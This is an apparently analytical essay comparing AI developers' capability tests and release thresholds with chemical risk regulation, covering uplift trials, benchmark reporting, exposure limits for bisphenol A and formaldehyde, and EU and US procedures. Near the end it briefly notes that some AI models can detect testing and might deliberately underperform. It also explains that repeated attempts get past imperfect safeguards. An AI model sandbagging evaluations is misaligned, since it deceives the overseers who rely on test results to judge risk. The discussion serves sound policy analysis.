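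Staff opinion was part of the evidence from the start. For Opus 4, a few technical employees each spent over two hours trying the model on their own work. Anthropic would clear the model if fewer than half thought it could fully replace a junior researcher and their median estimate of the productivity gain was below threefold. None of the four who answered the question about replacement thought it could. *Claude Mythos Preview*, another summary by the same publisher, reports that 1 of 18 thought Mythos Preview could, which is still far below half. But a fourfold productivity gain, if the median was similar, would have failed the other condition from 2025. The test was new, and Anthropic had warned that it would probably change these cutoffs.

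People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. METR (2026) surveyed people about the value AI adds to their work, and its own employees gave lower estimates than any other group. METR suspects they had in mind earlier research in which people's perceived gains differed from their measured ones. Counting output has problems too. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code per day, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

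The wording of the threshold also affects the burden of proof. Under the current version of Anthropic's policy, automation only has to be a plausible cause of a doubling. In the Opus 5 card, the company looked for an acceleration "attributable" to AI, which is harder to establish. The Mythos Preview figures would have been harder to dismiss under the weaker wording, although whether the trend is likely to speed up further also matters under the current policy.

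In *Claude Opus 4.6*, written about the previous generation of models, Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4.6 under its existing protections, but warned that the company's process was breaking down and was not on track to give reliable answers for Opus 5.

### Whether the reports support the companies' claims

Stein-Perlman's main criticism is that companies publish high scores and then declare their models safe, without explaining the connection or saying what result would change their minds. Google DeepMind, for example, supported its claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro's biological and chemical abilities with six multiple-choice tests and no comparison with people. OpenAI said its models could not succeed often enough at professional-level hacking exercises to be dangerous, but one had solved 70 per cent, and OpenAI did not say what percentage would be too high. He also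 calls Anthropic's cutoffs for the uplift trial and the 33 weapons questions "absurd".

A more systematic comparison, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025), supports much of this. It checked the reports on o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 against STREAM, the reporting standard described earlier. None of the three reports gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or concrete conditions that would have disproved its conclusions about the model. Anthropic stated cutoffs for individual tests but did not say which combination of results would have led to a different decision.

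When Reed and colleagues added human scores to Google DeepMind's results, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and roughly matched them on the other three. On one test, the experts answered a harder version than the model did, so that comparison favours the model.

They also found a case where a test's format hid an improvement. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59 per cent on virology questions with one correct answer each. In the harder format that the test's designers recommend, where the model has to pick out every correct answer, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. Choosing a format that can still distinguish strong models is a technical matter, and a better one would have helped both cautious and permissive readers.

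The companies could fairly object to some of the marks, because Reed and colleagues graded reports published before STREAM, and McCaslin had led the work on the standard. Before settling their assessments, the researchers invited each company to raise disagreements. They also found good practice to copy. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one of the three reports fully or partly met the criterion, though no report came close to meeting all 16 for any one test.

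The number of attempts has a larger effect than the format. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its one test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Stein-Perlman thinks that allowing several attempts usually gives the better measure, because people can often try again or pick the best result. On a set of biology questions, Opus 4 averaged 0.45, compared with 0.81 when counting the best of 30 answers. Anthropic relied on the average and had a good argument for it, which was that an attacker could not tell which answer was correct. The dispute is mostly about facts, and readers can judge for themselves if a developer publishes both scores and its reason.

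One commenter on Stein-Perlman's post argued that very high cutoffs are reasonable because the tests don't require long-term memory or continuous learning, so a model could match experts on a test and still be much less useful in practice. This is a plausible reason for a cutoff well above expert level, but the companies would need to make the argument themselves. The same commenter agreed that Anthropic's lack of transparency was a problem. Another commenter asked who decides what counts as a good evaluation.

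According to its card, Anthropic withholds some biological cutoffs and results because they are sensitive, but gives the complete assessment to outside testers. This partly answers the complaint about missing details, since a few specialists can check the company's reasoning, but it doesn't help the public see how the company weighed the two kinds of error.

Stein-Perlman doubts that test results have much influence on companies' decisions. But Anthropic had introduced stricter protections for Opus 4 weeks before he wrote, which is evidence against his view.

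Safety tests in general also lack stated value judgements. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79 per cent relied mainly or entirely on the share of answers that passed or failed. Only 36 distinguished harms by severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled justification for the distinction. A pass rate that counts every failure equally gives a rude answer the same weight as help with a weapon, whether or not the designers intended it.

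## How chemical exposure limits are calculated

Anthropic did not explain how it chose the cutoffs for its uplift trial. When regulators limit how much of a chemical people may eat or breathe, they usually publish the calculation. They use established rules to derive the limit from experimental results, although toxicologists often disagree about whether a rule suits a particular chemical.

### The starting dose

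Most of the experiments use rats or mice. Researchers give groups of animals different daily doses, leave one group untreated, and examine them all for harm. According to *New Approach Methodologies in U.S. Chemical Regulation* (Bettmann, 2026), a feeding study typically takes 90 days, while a cancer study can take two years and often costs $2 million to $5 million for a single chemical. Researchers state the dose in milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day, which lets them compare a mouse's dose with a person's.

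The no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL) is the highest tested dose at which toxicologists see no harm. If they test 1, 10 and 100 mg and see harm only at 100 mg, the NOAEL is 10 mg, even though harm could begin at 11 mg or at 90 mg.

The NOAEL also depends on the number of animals tested. Suppose a dose harms one animal in ten. In a group of 10, there is a 35 per cent chance that no animal shows the harm, compared with 0.5 per cent in a group of 50. A small study is therefore more likely to miss a danger and produce a NOAEL that is too high.

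The benchmark dose reduces both problems. Analysts fit a curve to the results from all the groups and find the dose at which harm increases by a chosen amount, often 10 per cent. They then usually take the lower end of that dose's confidence interval as the starting point. A small study has a wide interval and so gives a lower starting dose, which means companies and laboratories have a reason to run larger ones. But someone still has to choose the size of the increase, and using 5 per cent instead of 10 would give a lower dose.

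### A worked limit

Suppose a study of an invented chemical gives a NOAEL of 10 mg. A regulator does not simply allow people that much, because people may be more sensitive than rats, and some people are more sensitive than others. The usual practice is to divide by 10 for the difference between species and by 10 again for differences between people, which gives 0.1 mg. If the regulator adds another factor of 10 to protect children, the limit is

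$$\frac{10}{10 \times 10 \times 10} = 0.01 \text{ mg per kg per day}$$

A child who weighs 20 kg could then take in 0.2 mg a day.

Toxicologists call these divisors uncertainty factors. They are partly estimates of fact and partly caution, and the standard values do not separate the two. If people were ten times as sensitive as rats to this chemical, the tenfold factor for species would be accurate and leave no margin.

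This method assumes a threshold dose, below which the chemical does no harm. For many chemicals that cause cancer, regulators assume that there is no such dose. Under the linear no-threshold model, the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose, starting from zero. Analysts estimate the slope of the line from cancers at high doses. Suppose the slope for the invented chemical is 0.01, which means that every milligram per kilogram per day adds 1 percentage point to a person's lifetime risk of cancer. If the regulator accepts an added risk of one in a million, the limit is

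$$\frac{\text{accepted risk}}{\text{slope}} = \frac{0.000001}{0.01} = 0.0001 \text{ mg per kg per day}$$

This is a hundred times stricter than the limit with the factor for children, and a thousand times stricter than the limit without it.

| Step | Result (mg per kg per day) | What researchers measure | What is convention | What is a value judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the NOAEL | 10 | Harm at each dose | The doses and the number of animals | Which changes in the animals count as harm |
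| Divide by 10 for species | 1 | Sometimes, how each species processes the chemical | The factor of 10 when data are missing | How cautious to be about the gap |
| Divide by 10 for people | 0.1 | Sometimes, how much people vary | The factor of 10 when data are missing | How sensitive a person the limit should protect |
| Divide by 10 for children | 0.01 | Often little, for lack of studies on the young | The factor of 10 | How much extra protection children should get |
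| Use the linear model instead | 0.0001 | Cancers at high doses | A straight line down to zero | An added risk of one in a million |

Whether a chemical has a threshold dose is a question of fact, but experiments can rarely answer it directly. At a risk of one in a million, researchers would need about 3 million animals to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one cancer. Regulators therefore rely on evidence about how the chemical causes cancer. When that evidence is inconclusive, they have to decide whether it would be worse to assume a threshold that doesn't exist or to overlook one that does.

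The linear model has the advantage of making the accepted risk explicit. A regulator who divides by 1,000 never has to say how many people the limit would leave unprotected. If the linear model were true of the invented chemical, someone exposed to 0.01 mg every day would have an added cancer risk of 1 in 10,000. A regulator willing to accept that risk would reach the same limit by either method.

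### Bisphenol A

Bisphenol A is used in some plastics and can linings, and small amounts pass into food. In 2015, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU's lawmakers, set a temporary tolerable daily intake of 4 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. In April 2023 it replaced this with 0.2 nanograms per kilogram, which EFSA's *Re-evaluation of the risks to public health* (2023) describes as 20,000 times lower.

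The new limit rests on a study of mice whose mothers drank water containing bisphenol A during and after pregnancy. Researchers counted Th17 cells, immune cells that play a part in inflammation, in the young animals' spleens. In females the share of these cells rose from about 1.2 per cent without the chemical to 2.1 per cent at the middle dose and 3.2 per cent at the highest, according to Leist, Buettner and colleagues (2024), in *Controversy on health-based guidance values for bisphenol A*. In the full EFSA opinion, Lambré, Barat Baviera and colleagues (2023) turned this result into a limit:

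1. They fitted a curve and took the lower confidence limit of the dose that increased the cells by 40 per cent. This was 530 nanograms per kilogram a day.
2. They multiplied it by 0.0155, because a given dose leaves far more bisphenol A in a person's blood than in a mouse's. The result was 8.2 nanograms.
3. They divided by 2.5 for the remaining differences between mice and people, by 10 for differences between people, and by 2 for other uncertainties. That made 50 in all and gave 0.2 nanograms after rounding.

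Unusually, EFSA explained the extra factor of 2 with a probability. Its experts had estimated a 57 to 73 per cent chance that some other harm begins at a dose below 8.2 nanograms. They chose a factor large enough to make it equally likely that the lowest harmful dose was above or below the adjusted figure. The estimate is a technical judgement, and the experts differed substantially on it. Accepting even odds at this step is a value judgement, and a more cautious panel could have asked for 90 per cent confidence and used a larger factor.

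Two other public bodies formally disagreed with EFSA. BfR, Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment, derived its own limit of 200 nanograms, a thousand times higher than EFSA's, from studies in which male rats produced fewer sperm. It questioned whether an increase in Th17 cells is harmful and whether the effect matters in humans. According to BfR, the European Medicines Agency made essentially the same criticisms.

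| Agency and year | Harm in animals | Tolerable intake (nanograms per kg per day) |
|---|---|---|
| EFSA, 2006 | Lower body and organ weights | 50,000 |
| EFSA, 2015 (temporary) | Changes in kidney weight | 4,000 |
| EFSA, 2023 | More Th17 cells | 0.2 |
| BfR, 2023 | Lower sperm counts | 200 |

Leist and colleagues, writing for a food-safety commission of the German Research Foundation, think the mouse study should not have been used to set a limit. Nobody had repeated it, and its raw data were unavailable. The mouse researchers did not say what the animals ate, although ordinary rodent feed often contains soy compounds that can affect the same cells. A large US research programme had found no immune-related harm at much higher doses.

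EFSA accepted that nobody had worked out how large an increase in the cells leads to disease, but it classed the increase as harmful because it is linked to inflammation. It also noted that effects on ovaries, sperm and uric acid appeared at doses no more than seven times higher. The commentary *European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority* defends the cut, arguing that early signs of chronic disease are a proper basis for protecting people.

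The objections about repetition and raw data are strong, and another experiment could answer them. Deciding whether to act on an early sign before anyone has shown that it leads to disease is partly a value judgement, because it means weighing the risk of missing a danger against the risk of a false alarm. AI developers face the same choice when a model does well on a written biology test.

Whether the public's exposure to bisphenol A counted as a problem depended on which study was used to set the limit. BfR's *Bisphenol A in everyday products* estimates that adults take in 130 to 410 nanograms per kilogram a day, though it relies on older data and probably overstates current intake. That range is at least 650 times EFSA's limit, but only between two-thirds and twice BfR's.

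Regulators still have to turn a tolerable intake into a legal limit. After EFSA's 2015 opinion, the EU cut the amount of bisphenol A allowed to pass from plastic into food from 0.6 to 0.05 mg per kilogram of food. A 60 kg adult who ate a kilogram of food at the new limit every day would take in about a fifth of the tolerable intake EFSA set in 2015. In December 2024, the European Commission banned bisphenol A from most materials that touch food (Regulation 2024/3190).

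### Formaldehyde

Formaldehyde is a gas that manufacturers use in adhesives, wood products and many other goods. It irritates the eyes and nose, and long exposure to high levels can cause cancer. In January 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a risk evaluation that used a linear estimate of cancer risk from its Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), which assesses the toxicity of chemicals. Eleven months later, EPA's *Formaldehyde; Updated Draft Risk Calculation Memorandum* (2025) proposed dropping that estimate and relying on a threshold for irritation.

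The irritation figures come from volunteers in test chambers, so they need no factor for differences between species. In January 2025 EPA started from 0.5 parts per million (ppm), the lower confidence limit of a benchmark concentration, and divided by 3 to allow for differences between people, which gives about 0.17 ppm. The draft starts from a stricter 0.3 ppm but divides by 1, which removes that allowance. Chemical Processing's *EPA's Formaldehyde U-Turn Sparks Battle Over Science and Safety* reports that the resulting level is nearly double the earlier one.

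The default factor for differences between people is 10. EPA first reduced it to 3, reasoning that irritation happens where the gas touches the body, so differences in how people absorb and break down formaldehyde should matter little. It then reduced the factor to 1, citing one advisory board's view that irritation needs no such factor and a World Health Organization finding that children and people with asthma are not known to be more sensitive. A second advisory committee had recommended either 1 or 3.

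A factor of 1 leaves no margin if the starting point is wrong. EPA says volunteers reported no effects at a constant 0.3 ppm. But its summary of the four studies includes one from 1983 in which people reported discomfort at 0.24 ppm after the first two hours.

The change of model matters more for cancer. EPA argues that formaldehyde causes cancer by repeatedly damaging tissue, which takes weeks to years of exposure at several times 0.3 ppm. If so, a limit that prevents irritation would also prevent cancer. EPA's chemicals committee reported that most of the information it reviewed supported a threshold. Health Canada and the World Health Organization had reasoned similarly. Woodworking Network's *EPA releases updated draft risk calculation for Formaldehyde* quotes an industry panel that welcomed the approach.

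A worker who breathes 0.1 ppm for decades without noticing any irritation has no added risk of cancer under the threshold model. Under the linear model, the worker has a third of the added risk of a colleague who breathes 0.3 ppm for as long.

In January 2026, California's health-hazard office criticised the EPA's draft revision on formaldehyde for dropping a linear cancer estimate and the factor for differences between people, and said that the revision was not based on new science (OEHHA, 2026). *Attorney General Bonta Opposes EPA's Backtracking on Formaldehyde Risk* (California Attorney General's Office) reports that a group of states also opposed the draft, partly because it leaves out the harm that exposures too low to cause irritation might do over time. The states point out that formaldehyde can alter genes, which is a reason to doubt that tissue damage explains all the cancers.

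EPA's advisers give the threshold model more scientific support than its critics suggest. But adopting it without a separate cancer estimate means accepting the risk that the advisers are wrong, and workers with long exposures would bear most of that risk.

The draft's immediate effect would be modest. EPA would no longer count workers' inhalation of formaldehyde towards its finding of unreasonable risk for five uses, including recycling and laboratory chemicals, though it would still count skin contact. It would still find that formaldehyde as a whole poses an unreasonable risk.

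Public comment on the draft closed on 2 February 2026. As of July, EPA planned to propose restrictions in August 2026 and make them final in August 2027, according to National Law Review's *EPA’s 2026 Unified Agenda Includes TSCA Rulemakings* (2026). Revisions for individual uses may soon matter more, because a federal appeals court held in September that EPA must judge the risk of each use of a chemical separately. Legal 500's *EPA Sends Revised TSCA Risk Evaluation Procedures Rule To OMB For Review* (2026) reports that a matching EPA rule went to the White House for review on 4 November.

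### Default assumptions

The factors of 10 and the straight line are defaults, which regulators use until they have better evidence. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, an essay on what AI policy can learn from chemical regulation, describes why US agencies needed these defaults. By the early 1980s, agencies were deriving very different risks from the same studies because each extrapolated to low doses in its own way. The 1983 Red Book called for agencies to make their assumptions explicit.

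Explicit defaults can still change for political reasons. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the US nuclear regulator to reconsider the linear model for radiation, and the essay says the order cited no supporting evidence. EPA's deputy administrator later told staff to stop using IRIS. The essay concludes that the people who control the default assumptions also control the conclusions.

This claim is too strong for bisphenol A, where EFSA's and BfR's limits differ a thousandfold mainly because the agencies based them on different harms and studies. It fits formaldehyde better, because EPA reached a different result from largely the same experiments.

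AI testing has no standard measure of dose. The European Food Safety Authority and Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment set limits for bisphenol A that differ by a factor of a thousand, and the gap can be measured because both use nanograms per kilogram of body weight a day. Anthropic's uplift multiples can't be converted into METR's task lengths in hours or another company's score on a virology exam, so nobody can yet say whether one developer's cutoff is twice as strict as another's.

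There are also no agreed factors for the gaps between a test and the real world. One gap is that attackers may get more out of a model than the testers did. Better tools made GPT-4 Turbo about 14 times as successful in the hacking test described earlier. A default rule could, for example, double any measured gain unless the developer showed that its testers had drawn out nearly all the model's ability. Doubling would be crude, and AI evaluators have far fewer comparisons between tests and reality to base it on than toxicologists have between animals and people. But the rule would apply to every company, and a developer that wanted a smaller factor would have to produce evidence.

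Without default figures, an AI developer never has to justify departing from one. Because 10 was the well-known default, EPA had to defend using a factor of 1, and California could object to that particular step. Anthropic and OpenAI publish reasons when they revise their policies, but when Anthropic called a 2.8-fold uplift acceptable, readers could not tell whether another evaluator would normally have allowed 1.5 or 5.

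## Who tests chemicals, who decides, and how far AI is comparable

Chemical companies do much of their own safety testing, as AI developers do. Chemical laws specify who checks the results, who decides how much risk is acceptable, and when officials may consider the cost of a restriction. The European Union and the United States divide these tasks differently.

### Restrictions in the European Union

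REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, makes companies responsible for ensuring that their substances do not harm people's health. *What are DNELs?*, by Germany's accident insurance organisation DGUV, says that a company that makes or imports more than ten tonnes of a substance a year must calculate a derived no-effect level (DNEL), the exposure that nobody should exceed. DGUV publishes a list of these levels, but its *Explanations on the GESTIS DNEL List* says the values have had no scientific review.

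European chemical companies therefore set some of their own cutoffs, but a public body, the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), has published a method for setting them. RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, thinks a workplace should rely on a company's DNEL only if the company followed that method.

Authorities can also restrict a substance throughout the EU. *Restrictions process* (2007), the relevant chapter of REACH, sets out the usual steps:

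1. A member state, or ECHA at the European Commission's request, proposes a restriction and supplies the evidence for it.
2. ECHA publishes the proposal, and interested parties have six months to comment.
3. The Committee for Risk Assessment has nine months from publication to say whether the restriction is an appropriate way to reduce the risk.
4. The Committee for Socio-economic Analysis has twelve months from publication to give an opinion on the restriction and its social and economic effects.
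5. The Commission drafts the restriction. It must explain its reasons in detail if it departs from the proposal or does not take the opinions into account.
6. The member states vote.

The Commission and the member states, not the two committees, decide how much risk Europeans should accept. The law allows a restriction when a risk is "unacceptable" but gives no number, so they make that judgement for each substance.

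The separate opinions help outsiders see what a disagreement is about. ECHA proposed restricting five cobalt salts in the workplace. In 2020, its socio-economic committee found in a draft opinion that the proposed restriction was not the most appropriate EU-wide measure (ECHA, 2020). This objection concerned the measure and did not settle how harmful the salts are. The Commission ended the procedure without a restriction in April 2022 (European Commission, *Restrictions*).

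### Unreasonable risk in the United States

The Toxic Substances Control Act lets EPA restrict a chemical that presents an "unreasonable risk". Before Congress amended the law in 2016, EPA had to weigh costs against dangers when deciding whether a risk was unreasonable, as the environmental group EDF (2015) explained. The U.S. Code now requires EPA to decide this "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors", including when it reviews a new chemical.

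If EPA finds an unreasonable risk, it has to write a rule. It considers the chemical's benefits, the cost of the rule and the available alternatives only at this stage, and the rule must still remove the unreasonable risk. Suppose a ban on a solvent would cost $50 million a year and better ventilation would cost $10 million, and either would be enough. EPA could choose ventilation because it is cheaper. If only the ban were enough, its cost would not normally justify leaving the risk in place, although the law has some exemptions, such as those for replacement parts.

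EPA officials make a value judgement in the first decision even though they leave out cost, because the law sets no numerical threshold for unreasonable risk. They decide how much harm is too much in the same document in which they estimate the harm. The EU's committees leave that decision to political institutions.

Officials may also find it hard to ignore cost. Jacewicz (2020) argues that US agencies let cost influence their risk findings, which misrepresents the risk to the public and makes the agencies less accountable. She proposes an open triage step before risk assessment, so that an agency short of resources can choose which risks to assess first. An AI developer faces the same temptation if it knows that finding a model dangerous would delay a release.

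Outside scientists and the public can comment on EPA's draft evaluations. In June 2026, for example, EPA sent its work on five chemicals to its Science Advisory Committee on Chemicals, which scheduled a five-day public meeting for August, according to National Law Review's *EPA Announces Next Step in TSCA Review of Five Chemicals* (2026).

This careful process covers few chemicals, so rules about who decides have little effect on the rest. Legal Planet's *Everywhere and Forever All at Once* says that the original US law presumed about 65,000 chemicals already on the market to be safe, and that working through the backlog at the pace set by the legal deadlines would take an estimated 1,500 years. The EU barred companies from selling a chemical without data, but after twenty years most chemicals sold there still lack basic safety information.

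### From the benzene judgment to the Red Book

In the 1970s, better instruments began to detect chemicals at concentrations of a few parts per billion, and studies suggested that doses once considered safe might cause cancer. Agencies estimated the risks in different ways, and both industry and public interest groups sued them, as Miranda Bogen recounts in *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*.

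The US Supreme Court ruled on one of these lawsuits in 1980. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had cut the limit for benzene, which causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million in workplace air to 1. It assumed that no level of exposure to a carcinogen was safe, so it chose the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet. The Court struck down the new limit. According to the lead opinion, the agency first had to show that workers probably faced a "significant risk" under the old limit.

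The opinion described a one in a billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water as clearly not significant, but said a reasonable person might well consider a one in a thousand chance of dying from petrol vapour significant. It left the agency to choose a level between these figures, which differ by a factor of a million. It also let the agency make cautious assumptions when interpreting the data, risking too much protection for workers rather than too little.

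The dispute resembles the one about AI models in 2025. The agency had thought that being unable to rule out harm was enough reason to act, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, but the Court required a positive finding. The Court did not claim, however, that science could determine what "significant" meant.

Agencies now had a strong reason to estimate risks in numbers, and Congress wanted them to do it more consistently. The National Research Council's 1983 Red Book, which came out of this effort, divided risk assessment into four stages:

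- Hazard identification asks whether a chemical can cause a harm, such as cancer.
- Dose-response assessment asks how the harm increases with the dose.
- Exposure assessment asks how much of the chemical people take in.
- Risk characterisation combines the answers into an estimate of the harm.

Risk management comes after risk assessment. Bogen explains that when the two are mixed, assessors may adjust their estimates to support a policy, and politicians may present a policy as if science had required it.

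The Red Book acknowledged that the four stages involve policy choices, because assessors have to make assumptions, such as the linear model for low doses. It recommended that agencies state these assumptions openly.

*Everywhere and Forever All at Once* is much harsher on risk assessment, arguing that industry promoted it so that agencies could not act until they had calculated exactly how many people a chemical would hurt. EPA's reassessment of dioxin, for example, lasted more than thirty years and produced cancer estimates that differed by a factor of a thousand. The article proposes returning to simple triggers, under which a chemical's hazardous properties are enough to justify regulation.

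This history is a good reason not to delay every precaution until there is a numerical result. But the article's claim that risk assessment was never really meant to produce useful information goes too far. In 2014 the Commission ended a procedure on four phthalates, which make plastics flexible, without restricting them. It restricted them after a new proposal in 2016 took account of people's combined exposure from different products and both EU committees confirmed the risk.

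EU law also contains the kind of trigger the article calls for. When substances cause cancer, mutations or reproductive harm, the Commission can restrict their use in consumer products without consulting either committee, as it did with 33 substances in clothing, textiles and footwear. In AI, a capability threshold is closer to this kind of trigger, while a risk threshold is closer to the full assessment. Simple triggers allow faster action but produce more false alarms, because they do not depend on how much harm people would suffer.

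### EPA's toxicity assessments

EPA created IRIS, its toxicity programme, in 1985 so that its offices would use consistent figures. It kept the programme separate from the offices that write regulations, to protect the science from industry's influence, according to *A huge setback* (2026), a ProPublica investigation republished by Salon.

On 27 April 2026, EPA's deputy administrator, David Fotouhi, ended this arrangement. He gave the job of assessing toxicity to the offices that write the rules, and told them to review decisions that had relied on any of IRIS's more than 500 assessments. His memo, *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments* (EPA, 2026), justifies the change on the grounds that risk assessment "often includes science policy judgments". *EPA Moves to Dismantle the IRIS Centralized Chemical Risk Assessment* (Targ, Leopold and colleagues, 2026) reports another complaint,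 that IRIS made one-size-fits-all judgements.

The memo, like Douglas, assumes that assessment involves judgements beyond the data. Its point about those judgements is reasonable, because Congress may want more caution in one law than in another, and the office that applies a law should know how much. But an office that both estimates a risk and writes the rule can choose the assumptions that lead to the rule it wants. Chris Frey, who led EPA's research arm under President Biden, objected that decisions would now dictate the science.

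EPA could have dealt with the complaint while keeping the offices separate. IRIS could have published several estimates, each with its assumptions, and let each office choose the one that suited its law and defend the choice. Goldhaber warns in *Adios, IRIS* that the change risks bringing back the inconsistency that IRIS was meant to prevent. EPA says the memo will not put people at risk, and that any change to a standard or permit must still go through a process with public participation.

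### The radiation model

When President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 2025 to reconsider the linear model of radiation risk, he also questioned the duty to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). Under ALARA, which resembles the British duty described earlier, a nuclear operator that already meets the legal dose limit must reduce doses further where it reasonably can.

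In July 2026 the NRC proposed dropping the duty while keeping the model. It considered setting a level below which radiation would count as completely safe, but concluded that the evidence did not support one, according to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026). The existing dose limits would stay, though some workers could exceed them in special circumstances.

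The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, compared ALARA to setting a speed limit of 55 miles per hour and then telling people to drive as slowly as reasonably achievable. He also said the country urgently needs more electricity, partly for AI data centres. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists replied that without ALARA, companies would lose their incentive to maintain practices that protect workers and the public. Texas Public Radio reported in August 2026 that the change could take effect early in 2027 (*Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*).

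Under the NRC's own model, a lower dose is safer even below the legal limit, so ending ALARA would mean accepting some avoidable risk in return for clearer rules and cheaper reactors. Because the NRC did not change the science to fit the policy, people can see this trade-off and argue about whether it is a good one.

The outcome also qualifies Bogen's claim that whoever controls the default assumptions controls the conclusions. The order put pressure on the default, but the NRC kept the default and still proposed a looser rule.

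### The same tasks in AI

The table compares the four tasks described at the beginning with the corresponding work in chemical regulation.

| Task | Chemicals in the EU | Chemicals in the US | AI capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Companies | Pesticide makers must supply data; many older industrial chemicals went untested | Developers, with some outside tests |
| Who sets the accepted risk | The Commission and member states, for each restriction | EPA, when it decides what is unreasonable | Developers, usually without a number |
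| Who sets the cutoff | Companies for DNELs, public authorities for binding limits | EPA | Developers |
| Who reviews | Two expert committees and the public | Outside scientists and the public | Outside evaluators, mostly by agreement with the developer |

The first row gives little reason to object to AI developers simply because they test their own models. The second row shows a more important difference. A chemical company may run the study and even calculate a safe level, but a public authority can decide that the remaining risk is too high and restrict the product. In AI, the developer usually decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, although the European Commission has some power to overrule the developer.

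Companies can set cutoffs under public supervision, as they do with DNELs. A government could publish a method for deriving cutoffs from uplift trials and let each developer apply it. An outsider could then repeat the calculation, which was impossible with the cutoffs for Claude Opus 4. The method would need default figures that nobody has yet agreed on, but the government could revise poor defaults as evidence arrived.

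Policymakers could also require an AI developer that rejects an evaluator's finding to give detailed reasons, just as the Commission must explain its disagreements with its advisers. When METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim about automated research, METR could only publish its objection. Under such a rule, the developer would still make the final decision, but the public would learn whether it had disputed the evidence or accepted the risk.

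### Bogen's case for learning from chemicals

Bogen thinks choosing an analogy for AI also means taking a side on who should control it. People who compare AI to nuclear weapons tend to want arms control and a small group of experts with security clearance. Those who compare it to electricity want investment and few obstacles. Her own comparison with chemicals and radiation favours public agencies and open arguments about measurement.

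She thinks AI policy has the problem that the Red Book tried to solve. When a developer says a model is fit for release, outsiders often cannot tell whether the developer's choice of test determined that conclusion. If developers and policymakers separated risk assessment from risk management, they would have to say how much risk they were accepting, and the public could object.

Bogen also expects arguments about measurement to last for decades. She warns that unless public interest groups invest in technical expertise, companies will shape the methods by default because they know their systems best. She doubts that better measurement will end disputes about policy, and the histories of dioxin and formaldehyde support that view.

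She also draws a lesson about harms that build up slowly. A hiring system that always ranks certain candidates a little lower may do as much damage as one that rejects them outright, but people are less likely to notice the harm. The second phthalates proposal dealt with a similar problem by adding up exposures from many products. AI developers usually assess one model at a time, so they can miss the combined effect of several models that each add a little uplift.

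### Where the comparison breaks down

Bogen concedes that the analogy is imperfect. The number of AI models keeps growing, and a small change can alter how safe a model is, whereas the physics of radiation stays the same. Restricting a system that produces text also raises questions about free expression that restricting industrial chemicals does not.

For the procedure, the most important difference between chemicals and AI is how quickly AI models change. EPA normally has up to three years to evaluate a chemical and two more to write a final rule. If it had started evaluating Claude Opus 4 when the model was released in May 2025, the evaluation would be due in May 2028, almost two years after Anthropic released Opus 5. Evaluations can take longer than that. EPA gave formaldehyde high priority in December 2019, published its evaluation in January 2025, and proposed major changes to it within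 the year.

Chemical regulators have a partial answer to this, because they also face products that change. Manufacturers often replaced PFOA, a banned chemical in the long-lasting PFAS family, with a related one, PFHxA, which the EU then had to restrict separately. Five national authorities have also proposed restricting PFAS as a group of more than 10,000 substances. A capability threshold is similar because it applies to any model with the capability, including future ones. But group rules are slow to write. According to Arnold & Porter's *ECHA Committees Advance Broad PFAS Restriction Under REACH* (2026), the socio-economic committee expected to finish its opinion on PFAS only at the end of 2026 and could not yet judge whether the restriction was proportionate for some uses.

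Deliberate misuse is another difference between AI and chemical assessments. A filter that removes 99 per cent of a vapour reduces a worker's dose by 99 per cent. An AI safeguard that stops 99 per cent of dangerous requests may reduce the risk by much less. If each request has an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through, someone who tries 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers can also switch to a less protected model. An AI assessment therefore has to predict how people will respond to the safeguard, which is a smaller part of most chemical assessments.

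Test results also depend more on the tester in AI than in toxicology. Toxicologists draw out hidden effects by giving animals far higher doses than people receive, but they know how much higher the doses are and can use that figure to estimate the effect at lower doses. Elicitation has no comparable measure, so if one team spends two weeks on prompts and another spends four, nobody can say how much closer the second team came to the model's full ability. Some AI models can also detect that they are being tested and might deliberately underperform, which laboratory animals cannot do.

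Regulators cannot enforce a limit on AI the way they enforce one on a chemical, because AI has no dose. An inspector can check whether a clay shooting target contains more than 50 milligrams per kilogram of certain carcinogens, but no equivalent measurement shows how much dangerous capability the public is exposed to. The number of users is a poor substitute, since a single attacker might do nearly all the harm. Counting the people affected makes more sense for the hiring systems that Bogen discusses. Her analogy therefore suits everyday harms from AI better than the rare catastrophes that most capability thresholds are meant to prevent.

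Some of those catastrophes have no precedent, so there are no past cases to extrapolate from. Radiation scientists, by contrast, know from experience that high doses cause cancer, though they disagree about how to extrapolate from the high-dose data to low doses. The effects of low doses are hard to detect directly. About 40 per cent of Americans develop cancer, so in a million people the expected number is 400,000. If a low dose gave each of them an extra 1 in 10,000 risk, it would add 100 cases, while chance alone would typically move the total by about 500.

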